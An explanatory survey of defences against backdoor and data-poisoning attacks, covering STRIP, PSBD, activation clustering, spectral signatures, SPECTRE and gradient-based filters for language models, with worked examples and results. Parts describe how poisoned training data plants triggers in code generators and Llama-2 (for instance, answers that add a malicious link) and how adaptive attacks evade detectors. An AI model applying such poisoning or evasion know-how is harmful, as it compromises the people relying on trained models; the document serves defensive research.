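where N is the number of blends and H₁ to H_N are their entropies. A low score is suspicious. If someone blends an ordinary "8" with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, the model's answers vary. In one of the experiments, the trigger was a small square in the corner of a digit and the attacker's label was "7". The model answered "7" for every blend of an "8" with the square.

The defender sets the threshold using only clean images. On CIFAR-10, with one of the triggers, clean images' scores averaged 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.30. STRIP uses base-2 logarithms, so an even choice between two classes scores 1 instead of 0.693. Gao and colleagues assume that clean scores are normally distributed, which puts 1% of them more than about 2.3 standard deviations below the mean. For an FPR of 1%, they set the threshold at 0.28.

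The tests of STRIP used 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each of five combinations of dataset and trigger, with 100 blends per image. At a false positive rate of 1%, STRIP caught every triggered image in four combinations and missed 1.85% in the fifth, which used a square trigger on MNIST. It also worked with large triggers, nearly transparent triggers and several triggers in one model. On a traffic-sign dataset, ten blends per image were enough, and they added about 6 milliseconds to the 4.6 milliseconds an ordinary prediction takes.

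STRIP has trouble with triggers that work only on certain kinds of image. Gao and colleagues built a backdoor that turned seven CIFAR-10 classes, including dogs and cats, into "horse" but was meant not to affect ships and trucks. It succeeded on 98.2% of triggered images from the seven classes, against 19.7% for ships and 12.4% for trucks. When STRIP blends a triggered dog image with a truck image, it can weaken the combination of dog and trigger that the model has learned to respond to. Entropy was still distributed differently for clean and triggered images, but a defender with only clean images could not have chosen a good threshold. Gao and colleagues suggest inspecting the inputs with the lowest entropy. That is easier for someone checking a training set, who has all the poisoned examples available and doesn't need an immediate decision.

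STRIP is designed for people who receive a finished model without its training data. All these results concern inputs that contain a trigger rather than poisoned training examples.

SCALE-UP, a later detector, multiplies an image's pixel values instead of blending the image and checks whether the prediction stays the same. In a comparison published with *RPP* (2026), it caught all of the BadNets poison and 84.2% of the poison from WaNet, which warps images slightly instead of adding a patch. Its FPR was just under 20% for both. Bright clean images can also keep their predicted labels when scaled, so a stable prediction doesn't prove that an image contains a trigger.

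### From spread to shift: PSBD

Prediction Shift Backdoor Detection (PSBD) uses dropout to find poisoned training examples. Li and colleagues, a different group from the one behind Anti-Backdoor Learning, assume that the defender controls training and has a small set of trusted images, which need no labels. In their experiments, this set was 5% as large as the training set.

They began with plain MC dropout. A trigger is usually easy to learn, so they expected predictions to vary most for images in the trusted set, which the network had never seen, slightly less for clean training images and much less for poisoned ones. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 10% poison and tracked how much the probability of the most likely class varied. The expected gap appeared for BadNets poison and stabilized later in training, but it was unreliable for WaNet.

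Two of the attacks studied, including WaNet, use a countermeasure that may contribute to this. The attacker adds images that contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. Because the trigger no longer always determines the label, the network has to learn a subtler distinction.

Li and colleagues then looked at which class the predictions moved to when they switched dropout on. They defined the shift ratio as the share of passes in which the predicted class differed from the class predicted without dropout. This time they trained the network without dropout, added it only afterwards, and ran three passes per image at each of several dropout rates.

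At a certain dropout rate, the backdoored networks changed their predictions on about 80% of clean images but on almost no poisoned ones. This held for both WaNet and BadNets. Nearly all the clean images that changed class moved to the attacker's target class. The target in these tests was "airplane", so the networks classified photographs of dogs, ships and frogs as airplanes once enough of the network was dropped.

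When dropout was applied to a network trained on clean data, about 60% of the clean training images whose predictions changed were also reclassified into one class, "cat", so the attack does not cause the collapse towards a single class. The poison changed which class the predictions moved to and how firmly the poisoned images kept their original predictions. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the clean images again moved to particular classes, but mostly not to the attacker's target class.

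### The "neuron bias" explanation

Li and colleagues attribute the shift to what they call neuron bias. During training, some paths through the network become strongly tied to a particular class. A backdoor creates an especially strong path because the same trigger repeatedly appears with the same label. A clean photograph of a dog normally supplies enough detail to outweigh this bias, but dropout removes much of that detail, and the prediction moves to the class the bias favours. The model already assigns a poisoned photograph to that class, so the bias and the trigger both favour the same prediction.

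To check this, they compared the network's last set of feature maps for a clean image and a poisoned version of it. Feature maps are grids of activations that show where in an image a feature appears. The two sets of maps had little in common without dropout but became almost identical at a suitable dropout rate. The main illustration shows 64 of the 512 maps from a BadNets network, and marks positions as matching if both activations are non-zero and differ by no more than 1.

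The maps are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it. They show that dropout removes most of the difference between two versions of an image, which would also happen if dropout destroyed most of the information in both. Testing the causal claim would require finding the supposedly biased paths, disabling them and checking that clean images no longer move to the target class. Most of the Tiny ImageNet images moved to other classes, which suggests that the backdoor's path is not always the strongest. PSBD can still work in that case, because it needs only a difference in stability between clean and poisoned images.

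The explanation implies that predictions for clean images from the target class should also remain fairly stable, because these images too start out where the other images end up. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, some clean airplane images may therefore look poisoned.

### The score and its settings

A change of class is a crude signal, since some clean images keep their class but lose most of their probability. PSBD therefore uses a finer score, which Li and colleagues call prediction shift uncertainty (PSU):

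PSU = probability of the chosen class without dropout − average probability of the same class with dropout

The "chosen class" is the class to which the full network assigns the highest probability, even if the training label is different. In the experiments, the average is over three passes.

Two invented images show how it works:

| Image | Without dropout | Three passes with dropout | Average with dropout | PSU | Standard deviation across passes |
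|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.95 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Poisoned | 0.99 | 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

A low PSU is suspicious. The last column also shows how plain MC dropout can miss the difference. The clean image's probability drops sharply, but by a similar amount on every pass, so the passes differ little from one another. PSU detects the drop because it compares the passes with the undisturbed network.

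The dropout rate must be high enough to change the model's predictions on clean images but low enough to preserve its predictions on poisoned ones. The defender can't measure the shift ratio of the poisoned images directly, so PSBD estimates it from the difference between a trusted set and the full training set. It looks for a dropout rate at which the shift ratio on the trusted set is close to 0.8 and exceeds the ratio on the full training set by as much as possible.

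Suppose that 10% of the training set is poisoned, that clean images have a shift ratio of 0.8 and that poisoned images never shift. The ratio for the full training set is then 0.72, which is 0.08 below the ratio for clean images. If only 1% is poisoned, the ratio is 0.792 and the gap shrinks to 0.008, which random variation could hide more easily. PSBD nevertheless had a TPR of 98.2% and an FPR of 18.4% against the Adaptive-Blend attack at a poisoning rate of 1% on CIFAR-10.

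The last setting, the threshold, is the 25th percentile of PSU in the trusted set, and PSBD flags every training image that scores below it. If clean training images scored like trusted ones, the FPR would be 25%. The actual rates are lower, perhaps because the network is more confident on images it has trained on, so their probabilities can fall further. But PSBD sets the threshold the same way whether or not the data is poisoned, so it would probably also flag many images in a clean dataset.

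PSBD uses a network from late in training, when it has firmly learned the trigger. Looking for high loss doesn't work at that stage, but poisoned examples are easier to find by their stable predictions.

### What PSBD detected

Li and colleagues tested PSBD on three datasets with seven attacks each, repeating every experiment ten times. The poisoning rate was 10%, except for Adaptive-Blend, where it was 1% or 2%. They also ran STRIP on the same training sets. The table gives averages over the seven attacks.

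| Dataset | PSBD, TPR | PSBD, FPR | STRIP, TPR | STRIP, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 13.6% | 68.9% | 10.7% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 95.5% | 19.2% | 61.4% | 9.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 92.9% | 12.1% | 53.8% | 9.5% |

PSBD found far more of the poison than STRIP, although it also flagged more clean images. A looser threshold would have raised STRIP's TPR, but probably not enough to match PSBD's, since STRIP caught only 5% of WaNet poison on CIFAR-10. STRIP's blending may disrupt the slight warp that WaNet uses as its trigger, while PSBD's dropout leaves the image intact.

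PSBD also detected most of the poison from Label-Consistent, a clean-label attack. It found 99.2% on CIFAR-10, 94.4% on GTSRB and 83.9% on Tiny ImageNet. The Tiny ImageNet result was its lowest TPR in these tests, but the FPR there was only 3.9%.

Deleting everything PSBD flags also discards a lot of clean data. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, PSBD flagged all 5,000 poisoned images and 10.4% of the 45,000 clean ones, or about 4,700. Nearly half of the flagged images were therefore clean, and that proportion grows as poisoned images get rarer.

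An attacker who knows about PSBD might try to make clean images as stable under dropout as poisoned ones. Li and colleagues tested an attacker who could also interfere with training to do this. PSBD remained effective, partly because its rule for choosing the dropout rate selected a different rate. This result is weaker evidence that PSBD would work against an attacker who can change only the data and designs poisoned examples whose predictions shift like those of clean images.

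All these experiments used image classifiers. Li and colleagues leave language models to future work. The method would need changes to work on them, because a language model makes a separate prediction for every token and many continuations may be reasonable.

### Comparing with a clean reference

PSBD compares a network with a damaged copy of itself. Someone who has a clean model or clean data can instead measure how far each new example departs from it. Subedar and colleagues had already used activation distributions in this way. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a recent variant for classifiers, uses a small set of clean images to reconstruct the features of each suspicious image. The residual is the part that the reconstruction can't account for, and consistent residuals suggest poison. Yang and colleagues report an average TPR above 99.5% and an FPR below 2% on each dataset they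 tested.

The same idea suits systems that learn to predict an environment. A world model takes the current state of, say, a simulated robot and an action, and predicts the next state. An agent can then try out plans inside the model before it acts. Each training example, called a transition, records a state, an action and the state that followed. An attacker can poison it by falsifying the last of these. There is no class label, but there is a natural measure of surprise:

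residual = distance between the recorded next state and the reference model's prediction

In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) tested how well this measure detects poison. Their reference model had learned from a million clean transitions. The suspicious data were 5,000 new transitions for fine-tuning, up to 10% of them poisoned. Since the reference model had not trained on these transitions, it could not have absorbed the poison as the Bayesian networks had.

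A single large residual may be chance, so they used a detector that adds up evidence along a trajectory, a sequence of consecutive transitions. It keeps a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + residual − typical clean residual − allowance)

The allowance is a margin for ordinary variation. Suppose the typical clean residual is 0.30 and the allowance is 0.05. Residuals of 0.40, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.42 then give running totals of 0.05, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.17. The trajectory's score is the highest total, 0.17, so several modest errors close together can raise an alarm even if none would alone.

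Hu and colleagues set the threshold on clean trajectories, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%. They varied how strongly the attack kept the falsified states close to normal ones. The rates in the table are for whole trajectories rather than single transitions.

| Simulated task | How closely the poison resembles clean data | AUROC | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm pushing an object | Loosely | 0.864 | 40% | 6% |
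| Robot arm pushing an object | More closely | 0.550 | 8% | 6% |
| Robot arm pushing an object | Very closely | 0.509 | 8% | 6% |
| Humanoid walking | Loosely | 0.665 | 20% | 10% |
| Humanoid walking | More closely | 0.530 | 10% | 10% |
| Humanoid walking | Very closely | 0.520 | 10% | 10% |

The detector's performance fell to roughly chance level in both the humanoid and robot arm tasks. The humanoid figures are rough because that test used only ten clean and ten poisoned trajectories, so one trajectory changes a rate by ten percentage points. The robot arm test used 50 of each and showed the same decline.

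Even a world model trained on clean data makes small prediction errors on clean transitions, so the detector has to tolerate errors of that size. The attack kept its changes close to this size, so the residuals of poisoned transitions looked like those of clean ones. A more accurate reference model would force the attack to make smaller changes to avoid detection, but a defender with only a rough model of the environment can't distinguish small malicious changes from ordinary prediction error.

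## How are detectors built from a network's activations?

A network can label both an image of a dog with a trigger patch and an image of a real cat as "cat", but through different internal computations. Blending images or switching off units reveals this difference indirectly, through predictions that stay the same when they should change. A defender who has the trained network can look for the difference directly in its activations.

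Detectors of this kind rely on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in a network's activations. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. Even when it holds, the defender doesn't know the trigger, and so has to find the two groups and then decide which one is poisoned. Three well-known methods do this without a trusted set of clean examples. They examine one class at a time, because poisoned examples, such as dogs labelled "cat", are mixed in with clean examples that have the same label.

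### Splitting a class into two groups

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) train a network on the suspicious data and then run every training example through it. They keep only the activations of the last hidden layer, because earlier layers respond to simple features such as edges, which mostly add noise.

They then sort the examples by class and compress each example's activations to 10 numbers using independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data vary independently. Distances between points become less informative in thousands of dimensions, so the compression makes the next step more reliable. Compressing to 6 or 14 numbers worked about as well.

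The last step is 2-means clustering. The algorithm places two centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its points and repeats until the groups stop changing. It always produces two groups, even in a clean class, so Chen and colleagues tried three ways to tell whether one of them is poison.

The most reliable test is to retrain the network without one of the groups and then have the new network classify that group. If the group consists of patched dogs, the new network has never learned to respond to the patch and should classify them as dogs. The score is the number of examples that the new network gives their training label, divided by the number it gives the most common other label. A score below 1 indicates poison. In the experiments, poisoned groups scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.5. The drawback is the computation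 that retraining requires.

Comparing the sizes of the groups takes less computation. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70/30, whereas a class with 15% poison typically split 85/15. The third option is the silhouette score, which measures how much closer points lie to their own group than to the other. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 in poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 in clean ones, so the ranges overlapped slightly.

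Chen and colleagues originally tested the method on MNIST digits, photographs of American traffic signs and film reviews. On MNIST, they stamped a small pattern on some digits and relabelled each as the next digit up. With 10% poison, clustering the activations sorted 99.97% of the images correctly into poisoned and clean. Clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly, so the separation came from what the network had learned. Clustering the activations made no errors on stop signs with a sticker that were labelled "speed limit", or on positive reviews that ended in "travelerthehorse" and were labelled "negative".

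Chen and colleagues tested whether 2-means would split a varied class by a harmless difference, such as breed of cat, instead of separating the poisoned images from the clean ones. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class, and clustering still sorted at least 99.9% of the images correctly. They suggest that a backdoored network must still distinguish ordinary dogs from ordinary cats, so a patched dog keeps some of the activations typical of dogs. The network never has to distinguish one kind of cat from another, so training does less to separate their activations.

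That explanation works for dirty-label poison but gives less reason to expect that detectors will catch clean-label poison. A patched photograph of a cat, correctly labeled "cat", doesn't resemble another class, so only the patch can distinguish it from clean photographs of cats.

These 2018 results are now mainly of historical interest. The networks were small, the triggers were conspicuous, and the poison made up at least 10% of the target class, far more than many later attacks need.

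### Following the greatest variance

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each example a score instead of splitting the class in two. They collect the activations of all the examples in a class and subtract the class average from each. The result is a centred matrix, with one row per photograph and one column per unit in the chosen layer. Its top right singular vector, v, is the direction in which the rows vary most. Each photograph's score is its squared projection onto that direction:

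score = ((activations − class average) · v)²

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. A high score is suspicious.

In this invented example, the class labelled "cat" contains eight cats and two dogs with a patch. The layer has two units, one responding mainly to whiskers and the other mainly to the patch.

| Photographs | Activations | After subtracting the average (5, 3) | Score |
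|---|---|---|---|
| Two cats | (5, 2) | (0, −1) | 0.5 |
| Two cats | (7, 2) | (2, −1) | 4.5 |
| Two cats | (6, 3) | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Two cats | (6, 1) | (1, −2) | 4.5 |
| Two patched dogs | (1, 7) | (−4, 4) | 32 |

The direction of greatest variance is (0.71, −0.71), which runs from "patch and no whiskers" to "whiskers and no patch". A dog's projection onto this direction is −4 × 0.71 + 4 × (−0.71), or about −5.66, and its square is 32.

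The defender must also supply ε, an upper limit on the poisoned share of the class. The method removes the highest-scoring examples, up to 1.5ε of the class, and retrains the network from scratch. With ε at 0.2, it would remove three of the ten photographs, including both dogs and one of the cats.

Tran and colleagues prove that this kind of score separates the two groups if their averages are far enough apart:

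(distance between the two averages)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

Here ε is the actual share of poisoned data, which must be below one half, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. In the example, σ² is 0.5 and ε is 0.2, so the right-hand side is 15. The averages are (6, 2) for the cats and (1, 7) for the dogs, so the left-hand side is 50 and the condition holds.

The proof rests on how mixing two groups adds variance. Along the line that joins their averages, the gap contributes

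ε × (1 − ε) × (distance between the two averages)²

In the example, this is 0.2 × 0.8 × 50, or 8, out of a total variance of 8.4 in that direction. When the gap accounts for most of the variance, the top singular vector points roughly from one group to the other. The same gap adds little variance when poison is rare, so the condition requires a gap of about 7.7σ when 10% of the class is poisoned and about 24.5σ when 1% is.

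The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues say they did not try to find the best constant. It also guarantees only that some threshold exists where less than a fraction ε of the clean examples score above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples score below it. In a class of 1,000 with 5% poison, that allows up to 47 false alarms, almost as many as the 50 poisoned examples.

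The method did well against the simple attacks of the time. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, using a coloured pixel or a small X or L as the trigger. Across the eight attacks they highlight, the method missed at most 7 images when 500 were poisoned. When 250 were poisoned, it missed none in four attacks but 57 in the worst case. Even in that case, retraining cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, presumably because the 57 remaining images were too few to create the backdoor.

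Like clustering, the method failed on raw pixels. But it still worked when Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", and poisoned it with cars.

### Why the greatest variance can mislead

The direction in which a class's activations vary most may be unrelated to the trigger. Suppose that cats' activations have a standard deviation of 10 in the direction that varies with pose, but only 0.5 in the direction that responds to the patch. Patched dogs make up 5% of the class and vary as much as the cats do, but their average is 4 units away from the cats' in the patch direction.

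The variance is 100 in the pose direction. In the patch direction it is only about 1.01, which is 0.25 within each group plus 0.05 × 0.95 × 4² for the gap between them. Spectral signatures would therefore score the photographs by pose, and the patched dogs would get ordinary scores.

Yet 4 units in the patch direction is eight standard deviations, far more than any normal cat would show. The Mahalanobis distance captures this by measuring each deviation against the usual variation in its direction. If the directions are uncorrelated,

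distance² = (deviation 1 / standard deviation 1)² + (deviation 2 / standard deviation 2)² + …

A typical patched dog has a Mahalanobis distance of √((0/10)² + (4/0.5)²) = 8. A cat in an unusual pose, 10 units from the average, has a distance of only 1. For correlated directions the general formula is

distance² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where h is the example's list of activations, μ is the clean average and Σ is the clean covariance matrix, which records how much each unit varies and how units vary together.

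Whitening applies the same correction to the whole class. It rescales the activations so that clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction. In the example, the total variance becomes about 1 in the pose direction and 4 in the patch direction, so the patch direction now stands out.

μ and Σ must describe the clean cats, but the defender doesn't know which photographs are clean. Computing them from the whole class partly hides the poison. The standard deviation in the patch direction would be about 1.0 instead of 0.5, so the average patched dog would be only 3.8 standard deviations from the mean. Worse, whitening with that estimate gives the mixed class a variance of exactly 1 in every direction, so no direction stands out.

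Robust covariance estimation limits how far a small group of extreme points can shift the estimate. A common approach is to find directions in which the data vary more than they would under a normal distribution, remove or downweight the points responsible, and repeat the calculation.

### SPECTRE

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) combines these ideas. The covariance estimator it uses has a guarantee that holds if clean activations follow a multidimensional bell curve and the number of examples grows at least with the square of the number of dimensions. The paper's CIFAR-10 network had 4,096 activations per image and only 5,000 clean images per class, far too few for the guarantee to apply.

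SPECTRE therefore projects the activations onto the directions of greatest variance, keeping enough directions (often dozens) that the patch direction is likely to be included. Keeping too few can lose the patch, and keeping too many makes the covariance estimate unreliable. To choose how many to keep, SPECTRE tries different numbers. For each one, it removes the suspected poison, whitens the full class using the remaining examples, and calculates the average outlier score. It then chooses the number with the highest average. Comparing these scores across classes also identifies the class the attacker targeted.

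The squared Mahalanobis distance, used as an outlier score, adds up deviations in all directions, so noise can drown out poison that differs from clean data in only a few. Scoring by the top direction alone, as spectral signatures do, misses poison that is spread over several. Hayase and colleagues compromise with a quantum entropy (QUE) score, which gives a direction more weight the more its variance after whitening exceeds the expected value. The parameter α controls how strongly the score favors these high-variance directions. At α = 0, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of dimensions, and as α grows, it approaches the squared projection onto the top direction. They set α to 4 throughout. In a test with 500 poisoned images sharing a one-pixel trigger, the QUE score missed none, the Mahalanobis distance missed 3, and the top direction alone missed 118.

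They compared the three methods on CIFAR-10, mostly using photographs of trucks labelled "deer". In the three-pixel attack, the attacker splits the poison into three groups, gives each a different pixel and uses all three at test time. In the wave attack, the trigger is a faint periodic pattern. The table shows the attack success rate after they removed the suspected poison and retrained the model.

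| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| Wave | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 0.4% |

When 125 training images were poisoned with a one-pixel trigger, the attack succeeded more often with spectral signatures or clustering as the defence than with no defence. Hayase and colleagues explain that spectral signatures removed clean images instead of poisoned ones, so the poison made up a larger share of the class.

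SPECTRE also removed every poisoned image in nine tests of a clean-label attack, in which the attacker makes photographs of deer harder to recognise and adds a patch to each corner. Spectral signatures found none of the 62 poisoned images in any of the three versions of this attack. Clean-label poison can therefore be separated from clean data, at least when the attack strongly pushes the network to rely on the patch.

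Robust estimation accounts for much of the improvement. Of 125 poisoned images with a one-pixel trigger, SPECTRE found none without whitening, 51 when whitening with the ordinary covariance, and 124 when whitening with the robust estimate.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to activation clustering. Hayase and colleagues limited every method to removing 1.5 times the number of poisoned images, and for clustering they picked that many at random from the suspicious group. If the group was large, this would have left much of the poison behind even when the clustering worked. But they also helped clustering by specifying which group to choose.

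Their results for spectral signatures with 250 images are also much worse than those of Tran and colleagues, although both used CIFAR-10 and similar networks. The choice of trigger and classes probably matters a good deal. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also notes that the activations of clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 images do not separate well when the trigger is a single pixel.

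SPECTRE has done less well when tested by other researchers. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tried it against an attack that hides a backdoor in distilled data, a small synthetic set that stands in for a much larger one. SPECTRE separated the poisoned data on SVHN, a set of house-number images, but not on CIFAR-10. On STL10, another set of photographs, its accuracy never exceeded 50%.

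### When poison is no longer the minority

All three methods assume that poison is the smaller or more extreme group in its class. This assumption can fail badly even when poison is a small share of the whole dataset. For example, an attacker who poisons 10% of CIFAR-10 and gives all of that poison the same label adds 5,000 images to a class of 5,000, so half the class is poison.

If the invented class of cats contains eight patched dogs instead of two, the class average moves halfway between the groups. The direction of greatest variance is the same as before, and the cats still lie on one side of the average and the dogs on the other. But every dog now scores 12.5, while half the cats score 8 and half score 18. The score is no better than chance, even though the activations separate the groups perfectly, because squaring the projection removes its sign, which shows the side of the average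 an image is on.

The rules for deciding which group is poisoned in activation clustering have similar trouble. Comparing the groups' sizes doesn't help when they are equal, and it leads the defender to flag the clean cats when the patched dogs outnumber them. Retraining without one group may also fail. If the defender leaves out the real cats, the new network learns "cat" only from patched dogs, so it would probably misclassify the real cats, which would make them look like poison too.

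In their tests of PSBD, Li and colleagues also ran spectral signatures and SPECTRE on CIFAR-10 at two poisoning rates. These are the results for BadNets:

| Share of dataset poisoned | Share of target class poisoned | Spectral signatures, TPR | Spectral signatures, FPR | SPECTRE, TPR | SPECTRE, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | About a third | 97.7% | 47.5% | 100% | 47.3% |
| 10% | About half | 38.9% | 51.2% | 95.3% | 45.0% |

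Doubling the amount of poison made spectral signatures perform worse than flagging images at random. The published rates imply that each method flagged about half of the dataset, which is why the false-positive rates are so high. The usual rule of removing 1.5 times the expected amount of poison fails here because it would remove 7,500 images from each class, more than most classes contain.

The number of images flagged explains much of the failure that Li and colleagues report. They conclude that both methods fail completely on traffic signs and that all the rival methods fail against most attacks on Tiny ImageNet. Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 images, with 500 in each of 200 classes. If an attacker poisons 10,000 images drawn evenly from all classes, the target class ends up with those 10,000 and 450 clean ones. A method that flags half of that class, 5,225 images, can catch at most 52.25%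 of the poisoned images, and SPECTRE caught 52.2% of them in the BadNets attack.

Spectral signatures had a TPR of 48.0%, close to the 47.75% it would have if the flagged half included all 450 clean images. This suggests that its score separated the two groups but ranked the clean images, now rare, as the outliers. It isn't clear why this didn't also happen with SPECTRE, since its covariance estimate also assumes that most of the class is clean.

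An attacker can also make the groups harder to separate without adding much poison. The Adaptive-Blend attack, like WaNet, does this by adding correctly labelled images that contain the trigger. Li and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the dataset poisoned, or about a tenth of the target class. The groups remained partly separable, as spectral signatures found 60.8% of the poison and SPECTRE found 75.3%, both at an FPR of about 14%.

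### Poisoned code without a trigger

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tests these detectors on poison that has no trigger. The models it studies turn English descriptions into Python code. The attacker leaves the description in a training example alone and replaces the secure code with vulnerable code that does the same job. The attacker wants the model to write insecure code when a developer makes a similar request.

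This differs from most attacks on code models, which plant a distinctive feature such as a rare name or a line that does nothing. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), such attacks succeeded 100% of the time in every configuration, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

Improta fine-tuned three models, CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5, on 1,200 examples, of which 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% were poisoned. The two T5 models have about 220 million parameters each. A code generator has no classes to examine separately, so the detectors had to search the training set as a whole. For comparison, Improta ran Semgrep, which scans code for known kinds of vulnerability without using a model.

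The study reports the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. It is 1 if a detector flags all the poisoned examples and nothing else, and 0 if it flags none of them. For CodeT5+, the precision and recall imply that spectral signatures flagged about a tenth of the examples at every poisoning rate, so the table includes the score for flagging a tenth at random.

| Share poisoned | Spectral signatures, CodeBERT | Spectral signatures, CodeT5+ | Spectral signatures, AST-T5 | Flagging a random tenth | Semgrep |
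|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| 15% | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.70 |

Spectral signatures did clearly better than chance only on CodeT5+. With 20% of the data poisoned, they flagged a quarter of the poisoned examples, and half of the examples they flagged were clean. On CodeBERT at the same poisoning rate, they flagged only 2% of the poisoned examples but about 12% of the clean ones. The poisoned examples were therefore less unusual than the clean ones by this measure. The same kind of reversal can mislead a defender who looks for high loss.

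Activation clustering did little better. Improta tried four versions, combining two ways of compressing the activations with two clustering algorithms, and none worked consistently. The best F1 scores were 0.40 for AST-T5 and 0.34 for CodeT5+, both at 20% poison, where flagging every example would have scored 0.33. On clean data, one version wrongly flagged 61% of the examples and another flagged 1%.

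Semgrep did best at every poisoning rate but made many mistakes. With 5% poison, it found 35 of the 60 poisoned examples and flagged 80 clean ones.

Improta attributes the poor results to the missing trigger. A patch gives a network a separate route to its answer, but here the model learns to write vulnerable code from a normal description, much as it learns to write any other code. The separation could also be poor simply because the poisoned models barely learned the attack, which would leave little sign of it in their activations. Improta measured the quality of the models' code but not how often the poisoned models wrote vulnerable code, so it isn't clear how well they had learned the attack.

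## What do gradients, influence scores and training histories add?

Activations show how a network processes an example, but not what the network would learn from it. The per-example gradient describes how training on that one example would change the network.

In the last layer of a classifier, each entry of the gradient multiplies a prediction error by an activation:

slope for one weight = error on the class × activation of the unit

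The error for each class is the probability the network gives it, minus 1 if that class is the given label. Suppose an image of a dog with a patch, labelled "cat", produces an activation of 1 in a unit that responds to whiskers and 7 in a unit that responds to the patch. The network has not yet learned the patch and gives "dog" a probability of 0.99.

| Class | Error | Slope for the whiskers unit | Slope for the patch unit |
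|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.99 | 0.99 | 6.93 |
| Cat | −0.99 | −0.99 | −6.93 |

Training subtracts a small multiple of these slopes, so the weight from the patch unit to "cat" rises the most. The slopes shrink as the network learns the patch, so a detector that measures their size has the same timing problem as one that measures loss. But the proportions between the slopes don't change if the activations stay the same, and some detectors use these proportions instead.

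### Clustering gradients before training

In *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compute gradients before fine-tuning begins, when the model has not trained on the poison and so can't have learned to fit it. (This is a different group from Wu, Hong and colleagues, who hid backdoors in training data that raises benchmark scores.)

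The GraCeFul method uses each example's gradient at the output layer, which turns a language model's final activations into a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. In Llama-2-7B, this gradient is a grid of 32,000 by 4,096 numbers. GraCeFul applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the grid as a sum of smooth and rapidly varying waves, and keeps the 1/64 of the result that describes the smoothest waves. It compresses this to a vector of 32 numbers, sorts the examples into two clusters by the direction of their vectors and discards the smaller cluster.

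The transform is based on earlier evidence that models learn the low-frequency part of a backdoor faster. That evidence may not apply to a grid of gradients, where rows are neighbours only because their tokens have neighbouring numbers in the vocabulary.

Wu and colleagues tested GraCeFul on four question-answering datasets with 10% poisoned examples. The triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence or a combination of words in different parts of the prompt. The attacker always kept the correct answer and added an instruction to click a malicious link. GraCeFul reduced the attack success rate to 0% in all 12 tests on Llama-2-7B. It found 87% to 89% of the poisoned examples on WebQA and at least 98.4% on the other datasets. Judging by the published scores, it removed no clean examples on WebQA.

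The filtering took 40 minutes on one dataset, compared with 252 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning. The choice of layer mattered a lot. When Wu and colleagues took the gradients from the first attention layer instead of the output layer, the attacks still succeeded 60% to 99% of the time.

GraCeFul always produces two clusters, so it also removes examples from a clean dataset. If more than half the data is poisoned, it discards the clean examples instead of the poisoned ones.

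### GradSentry

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids clustering by scoring each example on its own. It shares some authors with GraCeFul and uses the same output-layer gradient, but measures how many independent directions the gradient contains.

Singular value decomposition breaks a matrix into a sum of simple pieces. Here, each piece links one pattern of activations to one pattern of changes in the token scores, and its singular value measures its strength. GradSentry keeps the first eighth of the rows and the first eighth of the columns of the gradient, without a cosine transform, and finds the 16 largest singular values. It divides each by their total to get shares p₁ to p₁₆, then computes the normalised spectral entropy:

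score = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₁₆ ln p₁₆) / ln 16

This score uses the same entropy formula that measures uncertainty over classes, divided by its maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1. If one singular value is 85 and the other fifteen are 1 each, the largest has a 0.85 share of the total and each of the others has 0.01. The entropy is then 0.829, and dividing by ln 16, or 2.773, gives a score of 0.30. If all 16 singular values are equal, the score is 1.

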